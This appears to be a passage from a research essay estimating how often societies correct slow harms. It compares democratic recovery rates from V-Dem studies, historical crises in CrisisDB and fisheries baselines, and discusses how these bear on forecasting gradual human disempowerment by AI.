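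Physical remains may supply an older baseline. Fish ear bones preserve a record of age and growth. *Mortality drives production dynamics of Atlantic cod*, a study covering 1,100 years of commercial fishing, proposes using ear bones from archaeological sites to reconstruct past fish populations. Converting death rates into numbers of fish requires assumptions about breeding that may not hold, but the method does not require anyone to have kept records at the time.

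### Measuring losses of influence

Few bodies measure how much influence people have over the institutions they live under. Job and wage statistics, for example, do not show whether a caseworker can still overrule the software that assesses benefit claims. Where someone does track this influence, there are probably also auditors, courts or unions that can object. A reference class built from well-documented losses of influence would then contain an unusually large share of corrections, even before allowing for losses that nobody organised against.

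The bounds would also be far wider than for fish. If researchers had data on a tenth of all such losses and found that societies had corrected 70% of those, the overall rate could be anything from 7% to 97%. In practice they would not know what share they had. Catch records include fish from unassessed stocks, so scientists have some idea of what they are missing, but losses of influence leave no comparable record. A harm that weakens the institutions needed to correct it may also weaken those that measure it.

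Baselines could shift quickly as well. Suppose caseworkers in a welfare office decide 90% of claims themselves before the office adopts AI, and 20% by the time anyone first surveys them. If the figure later rises to 30%, the survey will show a 50% increase, although the caseworkers' share is still only a third of what it was before AI. New staff, who never worked any other way, may see nothing to restore.

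Reported recoveries could also be false. An agency might report that a person now approves every automated decision. But if staff accept the software's recommendation almost every time because they have only a minute for each case, they have regained little influence. A better measure would be how often they change the outcome when they have good reason to.

The FAO's 2025 review sorted fish stocks into tiers by the quality of the information about them, and researchers could grade the cases in a class of slow harms the same way. For the baseline, they could use job descriptions, signed case files and minutes of meetings from before the software arrived. These records serve much the same purpose as the ear bones, because staff produced them for other reasons and they show who made which decisions. But many of the records, unlike ear bones, will be lost unless someone decides to keep them.

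## Democratic erosion and the many recovery rates from one history

Democratic erosion, in which an elected government weakens democracy step by step, damages the courts, press and elections that people would use to reverse it. This makes it a closer precedent for gradual disempowerment than smoking or overfishing, which leaves a fisheries minister's powers intact. Whether a reference class should contain only harms that weaken the means of correcting them is a separate question.

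*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025. Media censorship had increased in 32 of them and repression of civic groups in 30. Election authorities had lost independence in 25, and in 20 the legislature had become less likely to investigate government wrongdoing.

Erosion is also hard to recognise while it is happening. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes how leaders weaken democracy in small, apparently legal steps, so their opponents cannot agree whether democracy is in danger or they merely dislike the government's policies. In 2010 the Turkish government put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. Most were uncontroversial reforms, but several made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Many voters who wanted more democracy supported the package anyway, under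 the slogan "Insufficient but Yes".

Governments that eroded democracy still needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave people some leverage. Their history can show how often people recover influence when they have such leverage, but not what would happen once AI had removed the government's need for them.

### How V-Dem identifies a decline

Much of the research on democratic recovery uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 experts rate aspects of democracy in almost every country, and V-Dem combines the ratings into yearly scores. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how free and fair elections are and how freely people can speak, publish and organise.

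V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset applies a fixed rule to these scores. It covers every substantial decline in democracy, whether the cause is slow erosion or a sudden coup. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, set out the rule:

1. A decline begins in a year when a country's score falls by at least 0.01.
2. It enters the dataset only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10.
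3. It is over once the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or once five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01.
4. Its end date is the last year in which the score fell by at least 0.01.

Suppose a country scores 0.80 in 2000, 0.77 in 2001, 0.73 in 2002, 0.69 in 2003 and 0.74 in 2004. The decline runs from 2001 to 2003 and ends with the rise in 2004. It qualifies because the score falls by 0.11 in total.

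The dataset includes a decline whether it led to decades of dictatorship or people soon reversed it, and whether or not anyone raised an alarm or hired a lobbyist. This sampling is nearly independent of outcome, but it leaves out the earliest corrections. If protesters in the example had halted the decline in 2002, the total fall would have been only 0.07, too small for the dataset to include. A rate based on this dataset therefore describes only declines that had already passed its threshold.

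The list of declines also changes whenever V-Dem updates its data, because V-Dem recalculates the scores for all past years, much as fisheries scientists revise old estimates of a stock.

### Rates from 4% to 73%

Four groups of researchers have used V-Dem's scores to study recovery. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) examined how often a declining democracy avoided breakdown into autocracy. Nord and colleagues examined how often a decline in any country turned into a recovery, in the 2024 working paper and the version published in 2025. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined whether democracy lasted after it returned. Somer and McCoy considered only gradual erosion and counted the countries that regained their original score.

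| Source | Unit | Period | Starting condition | Definition of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | Finished decline | 1900–2019 | Democracy | No breakdown | 23% |
| Nord and colleagues (2025) | Decline | 1900–2023 | Democracy or autocracy | Recovery starts within five years of the decline's end | 52% |
| Nord and colleagues (2025) | Decline | Last 30 years | Democracy or autocracy | As above | 73% |
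| Bianchi and colleagues | Return to democracy | 1994–2022 | Democracy that became an autocracy and came back | Level holds for five years | About 10% |
| Somer and McCoy | Country | Since 1990 | Gradual erosion | Original score regained | 16% |
| Somer and McCoy | Country | Since 1990 | Gradual erosion | Original score regained and kept for five years | 4% |

An optimist could quote a recovery rate of 73% and a pessimist 4% while agreeing on what had happened in every country. In *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), the news site Vox compared the findings of Nord's and Bianchi's teams and judged them more consistent than they seem. Most of the gaps come from choices about what to count.

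### Which declines belong in the class

Nord and colleagues include declines in countries that were already autocracies. In the 2024 version, they found that 98 of 204 finished declines (48%) between 1900 and 2022 had reversed, and 54 of those 98 had begun in autocracies. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a country can recover in this sense without becoming a democracy. Of the 68 recoveries that returned a country to roughly its earlier score, 36 began and ended without democracy. Such a recovery may still matter to the people living through it, but it restores only the limited influence they had before.

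Many of these declines were not slow harms either. The declines that reversed lasted 2.9 years on average, and they include military coups and foreign invasions. Denmark counts as a recovery because its democracy returned after the German occupation. That recovery depended on the defeat of a foreign army, so it is poor evidence that a society would notice and reverse a gradual loss of influence.

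Somer and McCoy exclude such cases. They require a country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index to decline continuously for at least five years and to fall by at least 0.1 in total. They also exclude any country whose score fell by more than 0.084 in a year, the average annual fall in countries that had coups. The index covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections. Of the six rates in the table, theirs come closest to describing slow harms.

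However, the five-year minimum can understate recovery because it excludes any erosion that people halted sooner. Suppose 40 countries begin to erode gradually, and 15 stop the decline within four years and regain their original scores. Only the other 25 enter the class. If four of those later recover, the recovery rate in the class is 16%, even though 19 of the 40 countries, or 48%, recovered. A researcher could avoid this by classifying declines by their speed in the first two years instead of by how long they lasted.

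### Avoiding breakdown and returning after it

Boese and colleagues found 96 declines that began in democracies, of which 12 were still under way in 2019. In 19 of the 84 finished cases the country remained a democracy. They counted the other 65 as failures even if democracy soon returned, because they did not study what happened after a breakdown.

This choice accounts for much of the difference from Nord's result. Of the 44 recoveries that began in democracies in the 2024 version, 39 came after a breakdown. In Zambia, for example, the government restricted free speech and assembly from the early 2010s. Its hold on power seemed secure by 2021, but the opposition won that year's election. Zambia counts as a failure under Boese's definition because it became an autocracy, but as a success under Nord's because democracy began to return.

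Nord and Lindberg (2025) report in a V-Dem policy brief, *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, that 11% of declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 avoided breakdown and 46% reversed after breakdown. If both percentages refer to the same finished declines, the recovery rate is 11% when only survival counts and 57% when a later return to democracy also counts.

The 11% is less than half of the 23% that Boese and colleagues found. The brief's other figures show where the difference lies.

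| Declines that avoided breakdown | Boese and colleagues | Nord and Lindberg |
|---|---|---|
| Began before the mid-1990s | 8 of 37 (22%) | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Began later | 11 of 47 (23%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| Total | 19 of 84 (23%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |

Seven of the ten missing survivals come from the earlier period. Events after 2019 cannot have changed how those declines ended, so the gap must come mainly from revised scores or a different way of classifying survival. Nord and Lindberg do not explain the gap. They cite Boese's finding that roughly 80% of declining democracies break down, although their own survival rate of 11% implies a breakdown rate of 89%.

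V-Dem has also issued the brief in two versions with the same number and date. Both report eight survivals. The longer version counts 41 breakdowns among the 49 finished declines since 1994, which does leave eight. The shorter one counts 40 breakdowns, which would leave nine, and states that 22% of declines since 1994 avoided breakdown, although eight out of 49 is only 16%.

The 22% is consistent with two percentages that appear in both versions. Since 1994, democracy returned after 54% of breakdowns, and these returns made up 42% of all declines. Therefore 42/54, or 78%, of declines led to breakdown, and the other 22% did not. The brief seems to combine two different counts. Until V-Dem reconciles them, a forecaster should assume that between about 11% and 23% of declining democracies avoid breakdown.

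The time limit on a return also matters. Nord and colleagues count a recovery only if it starts within five years of the end of the decline, because after a longer gap it is harder to argue that people were reacting to the decline. They admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary. In Argentina, the military took power in 1966, and elections in 1973 restored democracy until another coup in 1976. That recovery counts because the gap was exactly five years. The return to democracy after the last dictatorship ended in 1983 was more durable, but it does not count because the gap was six years.

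According to the brief, no democracy has fully returned to its earlier level after a decline that lasted more than ten years, with Bolivia as a possible exception. Successful recoveries typically began within about one electoral cycle. This is discouraging for a harm that may take decades, but it does not prove that delay itself makes recovery impossible, because declines that last ten years are the ones that people failed to stop earlier, often because the government was stronger from the start.

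### Full recovery and lasting recovery

Nord and colleagues treat democracy as restored if a country finishes less than 0.10 below its starting score. A country that falls from 0.80 to 0.55 and climbs back to 0.71 would qualify. Somer and McCoy require a return to the full original score, so the same trajectory on their index would not count as a recovery.

The published version reports that 90% of recoveries restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. That figure covers only the 52% of declines that reversed, so about 47% of all declines ended with democracy restored or improved.

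Researchers also have to decide how long a recovery must last to count. Bianchi and colleagues identified 21 cases since 1994 in which a country went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. They counted a return as lasting if the country's democracy score did not fall by more than 0.05 in the next five years. Only Mali and Malawi passed. Both lost their democratic status in the sixth year, so a six-year requirement would have left no successes.

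Their headline figure, that nearly 90% of returns did not last, needs some adjustment. They give the success rate as 10.5%, which corresponds to 2 out of 19, although they list 21 cases. Five of the 21 ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Excluding those five leaves 2 out of 16, or 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 38%. Even this rate may be too low, because a return completed in 2019 could have failed by 2022 but could not yet have lasted five years.

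The test is also strict because V-Dem dates the end of a recovery to the last year of improvement, so the five years start at or near the country's highest score. A country that falls from 0.60 to 0.30, recovers to 0.62 and then slips to 0.56 fails the test, although it has kept most of what it regained. The 21 cases also exclude democracies that halted a decline before breakdown, and those may have less damage to repair. A low rate of lasting recovery is still a serious finding, but it applies to countries that had already lost their democracy once.

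Bianchi and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures. Leaders who weaken democracy leave allies and repressive laws behind. The politicians who replace them have reasons to keep the powers they inherit. Voters and foreign governments have become more tolerant of authoritarian rule.

Poland illustrates the first problem, because its overall score recovered while part of the damage remained. The Law and Justice party filled the country's constitutional court with sympathetic judges after winning power in 2015. It lost its majority in 2023, but the court and a president allied with the party then obstructed the new government's reforms. The new government had to choose between following legal procedure, which was slow, and removing the judges quickly, which would weaken respect for the law. Somer and McCoy nevertheless list Poland among the four countries that regained their original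 score.

Zambia's new president, Hakainde Hichilema, decriminalised criticism of the president but later obstructed opposition parties and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law. The *Democracy Report 2026* classes the country as slipping back towards autocracy, although it still technically counts as a recovery. A government elected to restore people's influence over automated agencies would face the same temptation to keep the control it inherited.

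These explanations are plausible, but they come mainly from recoveries that failed. As Geddes showed with economic growth, a researcher must also check the successes. Most recoveries before 1994 lasted, and if the old regime's allies also stayed in office in those countries, their presence cannot by itself explain the later failures.

Whether a country counts as having recovered can depend on when it is assessed. Sri Lanka's president, Mahinda Rajapaksa, weakened the courts and repressed journalists before losing the 2015 election to Maithripala Sirisena. Sirisena promised to limit presidential power, but in 2018 he dismissed the prime minister and briefly replaced him with Rajapaksa. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the following year. Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka to show how hard it is to rebuild institutions, while Somer and McCoy count it as the only lasting recovery among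 their 25 countries. By 2025, after mass protests had forced out Rajapaksa's brother, Sri Lanka's V-Dem score was the highest in its history.

In 2024, Nord and colleagues cited Moldova as an example of a country that had restored its earlier level of democracy. Two years later, Somer and McCoy placed it among six countries where a recovery had begun but erosion had resumed.

### Declines still under way

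The 48% in Nord's working paper leaves out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022. Counting them all as failures lowers the rate to 40% (98 of 244). If they all eventually reversed, it would rise to 57%.

The problem is larger for recent years. In the working paper, 32 of the 46 finished declines since the mid-1990s had reversed, or 70%, and the published version gives 73% for the last 30 years. The rule for ending a decline inflates these percentages, because a decline counts as finished within a year if the country improves sharply, but if the country settles into autocracy, the decline counts as unfinished until five years have passed without another fall.

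Suppose ten countries decline until 2019. In 2020, five improve sharply and the other five don't change. At the end of 2022, only the declines in the five that improved count as finished, so the recovery rate among finished declines is 100%. Two years later the other five declines also count as finished, and the rate drops to 50%. Russia and Türkiye are real cases of this delay. They left V-Dem's list of declining countries because their governments had established stable autocracies.

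A snapshot of unfinished declines can mislead in the opposite direction. Of the 44 countries in decline in 2025, 28 had started as democracies, and 15 of those had already broken down. This 54% breakdown rate is much lower than the rates for finished declines, but eight of the 13 surviving democracies had joined the list only that year or the year before, so many of them had not had time to break down.

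### The case for optimism

The political scientists Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao, and separately Daniel Treisman, argue that rich and long-established democracies rarely fail. Kaufman (2025) reports Treisman's observation that the share of countries that are democracies remains close to its all-time high, although the share that are liberal democracies has fallen from 24% to 19% since 2010. Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, attribute that resilience to economic development, urbanisation and the difficulty of consolidating authoritarian rule. When Chong and Gradstein allow for the historical mix of cases in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears.

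Boese and colleagues provide some support for this optimism. Before a decline begins, a democracy has about a 98% chance of getting through any given year without one. But a small annual risk accumulates. They counted 96 declines in 4,374 years of democratic government at risk, which is 2.2% a year. If the risk were constant, a democracy's chance of going 30 years without a decline would be

(1 − 0.022)³⁰ ≈ 51%

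Nord and Lindberg's figure for the period since 1994 is similar, at 54%.

In Boese's analysis, richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but once a decline had begun, they were no more likely to avoid breakdown. Courts that could constrain the government were associated with better chances at both stages. These are correlations, and too few rich democracies have declined to support strong conclusions. They still matter for the argument from past corrections, which concerns what people do after a harm has started. A forecaster should not assume that a rich country would reverse a loss of influence just because rich countries seldom suffer one.

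Kaufman accepts that outright collapse has been far from catastrophic but objects that studies of breakdown miss the many more declines that stop short of breakdown. According to Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026), only about 32% of the substantial movements towards or away from democracy in V-Dem's dataset end in a change of regime. Counting only breakdowns therefore leaves out many of the losses of influence that most resemble gradual disempowerment.

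For example, Nord and Lindberg listed the United States in January 2025 as a democracy that had avoided breakdown. The 2026 report, which covers 2025, puts it among the countries in decline. Its score for legislative limits on the president fell by a third that year, while its election scores remained stable. A study that counts only breakdowns would record no loss, because the country was still a democracy.

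The recovery rate also depends on whether we count countries or people. At the end of 2025 the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but 74% of people lived in the autocracies. Counting countries gives a recovery in the Maldives as much weight as one in Brazil.

### Which rate fits which question about disempowerment

The rate at which declining democracies avoid breakdown is the right starting point for estimating whether people would stop a loss of influence while they could still remove their rulers. Boese and colleagues put that rate at 23%, and Nord and Lindberg put it at 11%.

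The chance of regaining influence after such a loss corresponds to the share of democracies that recovered soon after breaking down, which is roughly 50% in the longer version of Nord and Lindberg's brief. The brief's 46% is lower because it is a share of all declines, including those that stopped short of breakdown. The 50% rate is the hardest to apply to AI, because people restored democracy through protests, elections and opposition coalitions, or with outside help, while governments still depended on their cooperation.

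Bianchi's two out of 16 is the relevant figure for whether regained influence would last. The 52% and 73% rates are much broader, measuring how often political deterioration of any kind, in any country, is followed fairly soon by improvement. They provide little evidence about whether people would completely and permanently undo a gradual loss of influence.

Somer and McCoy's rates are the most direct evidence on that last question and the closest to a base rate of correction. One of their 25 countries had met the five-year standard by April 2026. Three more had regained their original scores too recently to judge, and six had begun to improve but had not yet regained theirs. If all nine recover fully and stay recovered, the rate will rise from 4% to 40%. The other 15 were still eroding or had started to erode again, and some could recover too.

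Even if researchers agreed on this recovery rate, it might be too high for AI-driven disempowerment. Most recent recoveries began when voters replaced the leader who had weakened democracy, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023. Gradual disempowerment may have no such leader, and a change of government would not by itself return work and decisions to people once firms and agencies had reorganised around AI.

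## Historical crises that had already become severe

Studies of democratic recovery cover little more than a century, while the Crisis Database (CrisisDB) reaches back to prehistory. CrisisDB is part of Seshat, a databank on past societies. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) used CrisisDB to compare 168 crises up to the industrial age, to avoid relying on a few famous cases such as the fall of the Roman Empire.

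A crisis here means a period of high stress in which unrest, failing institutions or political instability seem to be increasing compared with the previous 50 years or so. According to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), a summary of the preprint, the team consulted historians, searched the literature and collected 250 candidate crises, then dropped 82 that lacked enough reliable data.

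For each crisis, the researchers recorded which of 15 consequences occurred, including epidemics, civil war, conquest and the assassination of a ruler. They used the total to measure severity. They also recorded reforms made during the crisis or soon afterwards, such as wider voting rights or better conditions for workers.

### What the crises led to

The consequences varied widely, and the occurrence of one predicted the others poorly. In the 2024 preprint, Hoyer and colleagues report that a society's size, religion, administration and date also predicted the consequences poorly, and they conclude that there is no typical crisis.

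According to FJehn, about half of the crises involved civil war and about 5% ended in some form of collapse. Most crises led to no reform, and severe ones led to no more reform than mild ones. These figures come from the preprint, which appeared nearly two years before the journal version, so a forecaster should check them against the final data.

The 5% also does not show that 95% of states survived if it comes from the collapse category in Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the records behind the analysis. For the “Collapse of Old Kingdom state” in Egypt, the coders marked collapse as absent, explaining in their notes that they accepted a decline in population but not a collapse. The category therefore seems to mean a drastic loss of people. The coders also marked collapse as absent for the end of China's Qin and Qing dynasties and of the Ottoman Empire.

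The team's own summary sounds much bleaker. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026), in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, write that the “vast majority” of cases ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. Both descriptions can be true because a crisis needs only one of these outcomes to count as having ended badly. If four bad outcomes each occurred independently in 40% of crises, the share with at least one would be

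1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

None of these figures is a base rate of correction. The severity score measures upheaval, and a society could lose its influence over government without experiencing any of the 15 consequences. The reform records are closer to a base rate, but they show only that rulers changed something, not whether the harm then decreased.

### Revolution and reform

FJehn reports that reform followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and 23% of those that did not. If revolutions caused the difference, AI could make reform less likely, because automated police and soldiers could make revolution much harder.

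Part of the association between revolution and reform may come from the definitions. The team defined a revolution as an attempt to overthrow a government through mass mobilisation to create new political institutions. When revolutionaries succeed, they usually write new rules, which coders may then record as reforms. A weak government is also easier to overthrow and to push into concessions, so its weakness could explain both events. And since the team counted reforms made during a crisis, some of those reforms may have come before the revolution.

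Seshat records successful revolutions separately, which allows a better test. If reform was also unusually common after failed revolutions, the threat of revolt probably influenced rulers who stayed in power. If it was unusually common only after successful ones, the association would mainly show that new rulers change the rules.

Gaps in the records make the comparison less certain. At least 12 of Seshat's 169 entries seem to mark as disputed whether a revolution occurred. Six of those 12 list at least one reform, five list none and one appears to have no information, so the two percentages depend partly on how the researchers classified these cases. In older cases, such as the Classic Maya collapse, the coders inferred that there was no revolution but apparently could not tell whether there were reforms. Suppose that, of 100 crises without a revolution, 23 had recorded reforms and 30 had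 no evidence either way. The reform rate is 23% if the researcher counts missing evidence as no reform, but 33% if the researcher leaves those 30 cases out.

Even if revolutions do cause reform, most reforms may have happened without one. Let x be the share of crises that included a revolution. Reforms with and without a revolution are equally common when

0.65x = 0.23(1 − x)

which gives x ≈ 0.26. If fewer than about 26% of crises included a revolution, most of the crises that led to reform did not include one.

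However, people can put heavy pressure on rulers without a revolution. In 494 BCE the plebeians, Rome's common citizens, refused to march to war and left the city. The patricians, the hereditary elite, could not manage without them and agreed to let them elect tribunes, officials who could veto the Senate's decisions. Seshat lists the whole conflict between the two groups, which lasted until 287 BCE, as a disputed case of revolution, but the plebeians' leverage in 494 came from withholding their labour as soldiers and workers.

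The 23% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of reform once AI has made revolution impossible, because crises without a revolution still include strikes, riots and mass refusals to fight. If machines had done the fighting and farming, the plebeians' departure would have hurt the patricians much less.

### Late entry

CrisisDB includes a case only if historians have identified a crisis. It therefore probably misses cases where a government relieved the pressure early enough to prevent a crisis, which makes its reform rate too low. It probably also misses cases where a society lost its influence so quietly that nobody described the loss as a crisis, which makes the rate too high.

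Suppose 100 societies come under similar pressure. In both scenarios below, 40 of them enter the database and 10 of those reform.

| Result | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure relieved before a crisis | 40 | 10 |
| Crisis followed by reform | 10 | 10 |
| Crisis without reform | 30 | 30 |
| Decline without a crisis | 20 | 50 |
| Reform rate in the database | 25% | 25% |
| Correction rate among all 100, if every reform works | 50% | 20% |

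The database rate is too low in scenario A and too high in scenario B, and the recorded crises look identical in both. A researcher can tell the scenarios apart only by finding some of the missing societies.

The team looked for crises that never fully developed. In the Medang Kingdom of Indonesia, for example, rival ruling families of different religions had a largely non-violent conflict in the 8th century, which many historians would not call a crisis. Including such cases reduces the bias toward severe crises, but only where the conflict was visible enough to leave evidence. FJehn also suspects that the database contains too few minor crises, because people were less likely to record periods in which almost nothing happened.

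This problem is worse for gradual disempowerment. As with lobbying records, the most complete losses of influence may leave no trace, because people with no leverage left have little reason to revolt.

Dating a crisis from when it was already severe also distorts response times. *Crises Averted*, a companion study by much of the same team, dates the American crisis of the early 20th century from 1914, when industrial violence was at its height. Yet it credits the outcome partly to the government's mediation of a 1902 coal strike and to a 1908 law that helped injured railway workers claim compensation. The response therefore began 12 years before the study's start date for the crisis, but about 30 years after the protests of the 1870s.

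### Four crises that ended mildly

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four societies in which unrest broke out but did not lead to civil war or collapse. It draws on structural-demographic theory, which attributes instability to falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and a state short of money.

| Society | Dates of the crisis | Main reforms | Later events |
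|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman Republic | 494–287 BCE | Tribunes, debt relief, land for farmers | Political violence and civil wars from 133 BCE |
| England | 1819–1838 | Wider voting rights, labour laws | No revolution |
| Russia | 1855–1881 | End of serfdom | Revolutions in 1905 and 1917 |
| United States | 1914–1939 | Union rights, income tax, pensions | Trends reversed from the 1970s |

In each case, enough powerful people supported reform, even though it required some sacrifice from them, and the reforms dealt with several grievances at once. The state also had to be able to sustain the reforms, which Russia largely failed to do.

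Studying successes is a sensible way to look for mechanisms, because researchers can trace who made concessions and why. For instance, John D. Rockefeller Jr was an owner of the mines involved in the Colorado Coalfield War of 1913 and 1914, and after the violence he began to promote bargaining with workers' elected representatives. This suggests that violent unrest can change an employer's mind, and researchers can look for the same sequence elsewhere.

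Testing a mechanism also requires looking at societies that failed. The four successful societies had all expanded by conquest before their crises, which gave them extra resources, and Rome and England could send people to settle abroad. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages may explain part of the success. Without failures for comparison, we cannot tell how much was due to conquest and how much to reform.

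The 2026 brief adds a contrasting case, 14th-century Egypt, whose Mamluk rulers responded to floods and plague by building monuments instead of relieving hardship, and civil war followed. One failure that fits the theory is weak evidence, and researchers also need to know how often violence broke out even though elites supported reform. The late Roman Republic may be an example. Some wealthy Romans backed reform, but senators who opposed it murdered the tribune Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BCE, and a century of intermittent civil war began.

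The four cases cannot provide a rate, because the team selected them for their mild outcomes. Dividing four by 168 would not give one either, since the team names other societies that had mild outcomes, including the Phoenician city-states at the end of the Bronze Age. Hoyer and colleagues call for a large, systematically chosen sample before drawing general conclusions.

A society can also reach a mild outcome without correcting the underlying problem. The study notes that some governments calmed unrest partly by suppressing dissent or exploiting people in their colonies. A state that used AI to prevent every protest would avoid a violent crisis, but its people would not regain any influence.

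England's case shows that even a well-documented success can be uncertain. The Chartists, a mass movement named after the People's Charter of 1838, demanded the vote for all adult men and five other changes to Parliament. *Crises Averted* states that Parliament largely adopted their programme and gave all men the vote in 1867. But Parliament did not give all men the vote until 1918, and Hoyer and colleagues date full enfranchisement to 1928 in their later brief. Seshat's entry on the Chartists ends in 1848 and records that their demands had failed, but it also records a reform of voting rights. That reform is probably the 1832 act, which came before the Charter and did not give the vote to the working men who later supported it.

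The sources disagree about whether one law was a reform or a grievance. *Crises Averted* describes the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to increase support for people who could not work. Seshat's entry describes it as taking away money, food and clothing that poor people had received outside the workhouse, which provoked widespread opposition. Seshat's description better explains the protests. A researcher who counted every new welfare law as a reform could therefore record a law that harmed poor people as a correction.

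### Whether Russia corrected anything

Russia is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Serfdom tied farming families to the land and obliged them to pay or work for a landlord. Tsar Alexander II came to power during the Crimean War, which Russia conceded in 1856, and then began a series of reforms. In 1861 the government announced the end of serfdom. To win over the nobility, it made freed serfs pay for their land. Their total payments hardly fell, and many ended up with less land or poorer soil than before.

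*Crises Averted* presents the reforms as having calmed unrest, although it notes that uprisings continued for a time. Finkel and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion by comparing former serfs with peasants on state land, whom the emancipation affected differently. Unrest rose sharply among the former serfs after the announcement, and the government sent in troops. If the causes had been common to all peasants, unrest should also have risen among those on state land. This comparison is stronger evidence than the general decline in unrest later in the decade, because it helps to separate the effect of the reform from other changes. It suggests that the reform, which was supposed to prevent unrest, at first provoked it.

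Revolutionaries assassinated Alexander II in 1881. The period of reform ended under his successor, whom Macmillan's *The “Great Reforms” in Russia* calls “a determined reactionary”. Hoyer and colleagues concede that Russia may have merely delayed its crisis. Revolution brought down the monarchy in 1917, 56 years after the reforms of 1861, but an earlier revolution had already broken out in 1905, 44 years after them. Over a 50-year period, the reforms therefore succeeded if the test is whether the monarchy survived, but not if the test is whether Russia avoided revolution.

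The answer also depends on which harm the researcher means. Emancipation counts as a correction of serfdom because it ended the landlords' legal hold over the serfs, and the monarchy never restored it. It did not correct rural poverty or give peasants a say in national government. Russia had no elected parliament until 1906, after the 1905 revolution. In a reference class of lost influence, a researcher should list bondage to a landlord and exclusion from national politics as separate harms, and count only the first as corrected by Alexander's reforms.

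## Whether to restrict the class to harms that weaken the institutions needed to correct them

Asbestos killed workers for a century without making Parliament any less able to ban it. But a government that takes control of the courts and the press removes some of the means by which people could stop it. Courts, the press, legislatures, elections and organised labour are correcting institutions, meaning bodies and powers that could stop a harm. If AI would weaken them, a forecaster must decide whether asbestos, smoking and overfishing belong in the reference class for gradual disempowerment.

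Suppose a reference class contains 50 slow harms, ten of which weakened the institutions needed to correct them. Societies corrected two of those ten and 24 of the other 40. The correction rate is then 52% for the whole class but 20% for the restricted one. These numbers are illustrative, as are the inputs to the later calculations, because nobody has yet compiled such a class.

### Why the restriction might be right

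The case for restricting the class is that a harm should be harder to correct if it takes away people's power to correct it. A society corrects a harm only if someone has both a reason to act and the power to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would take away the power. Similarly, doctors could not have predicted the course of HIV from how often people recover from influenza, because HIV attacks immune cells that the body needs to fight it.

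Reichenbach's advice to use the most specific class with good statistics also favours the restriction. But in 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon added the condition that a feature should narrow the class only if it is relevant to the prediction. For example, keeping only the harms that began in odd-numbered years would make the class more specific without improving the forecast.

So far, the evidence that institutional weakening matters is indirect. Declining democracies were more likely to avoid breakdown if their courts could constrain the government, and fish stocks did better in regions with stronger management. But neither finding compares harms that weakened institutions with harms that did not, and the case for the restriction depends on that comparison.

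Even that comparison could mislead, because in the most obvious cases of institutional weakening, a ruler fought to keep the courts or the press weak. If societies corrected few of these harms, the ruler's resistance may be the reason, and AI-driven disempowerment may have no such ruler. A researcher should therefore look for harms that weakened institutions as a side effect, even though they are harder to find.

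### Working with few cases

Suppose a researcher finds only eight harms that weakened the institutions needed to correct them, and societies corrected two of the eight. The correction rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 65%. The interval includes 50%, so the researcher cannot conclude from these cases that such harms are harder to correct than others. The researcher would need about 23 harms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between correction rates of 20% and 60%.

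V-Dem's records contain more than enough declines to reach that number, but they are all of one type. A restricted class made up mostly of them would measure how often people recover from bad governments.

A researcher with a small sample can use partial pooling, which combines the rate in the restricted class with the rate in a broader one. Let k be the number of corrections among n restricted cases, and let p be the correction rate in the broad class. The researcher also chooses m, the number of cases that the broad rate should count for. Then

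pooled rate = (k + mp) / (n + m)

If the broad rate is 50% and is given the weight of ten cases, the pooled rate is (2 + 5) / (8 + 10), or 39%, and the 95% interval narrows to about 18% to 62%. The broad rate matters less as restricted cases accumulate. With 20 corrections in 80 restricted cases, the same calculation gives 28%, close to the restricted class's 25%.

The choice of m gives the researcher some freedom to bend the result, but past cases can guide it. If correction rates for different kinds of slow harm have a standard deviation of s around the broad rate, a suitable value is

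m = p(1 − p)/s² − 1

With a broad rate of 50% and a standard deviation, s, of 15 percentage points, m is about 10. If the rates vary more between kinds of harm, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the broad rate is a weaker guide to any one kind, so m falls to 3 and the pooled rate to 32%. The researcher could estimate s by comparing the rates for health hazards, fish stocks and other groups of cases.

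The broad class must exclude the eight restricted cases so that they aren't counted twice. Pooling also assumes that the restricted harms are one kind among many and that their correction rate is probably close to the others. Someone persuaded by the comparison with HIV will reject that assumption, so the researcher should also report the unpooled rate.

### Separating the premise from the rate

Restricting the class also assumes that AI would weaken correcting institutions, which is part of what people disagree about. A forecaster can avoid building this assumption into the choice of cases by estimating it separately. Let q be the probability that AI-driven disempowerment weakens correcting institutions, r1 the correction rate for past harms that did so, and r0 the rate for the rest. The probability of correction is

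P = q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0

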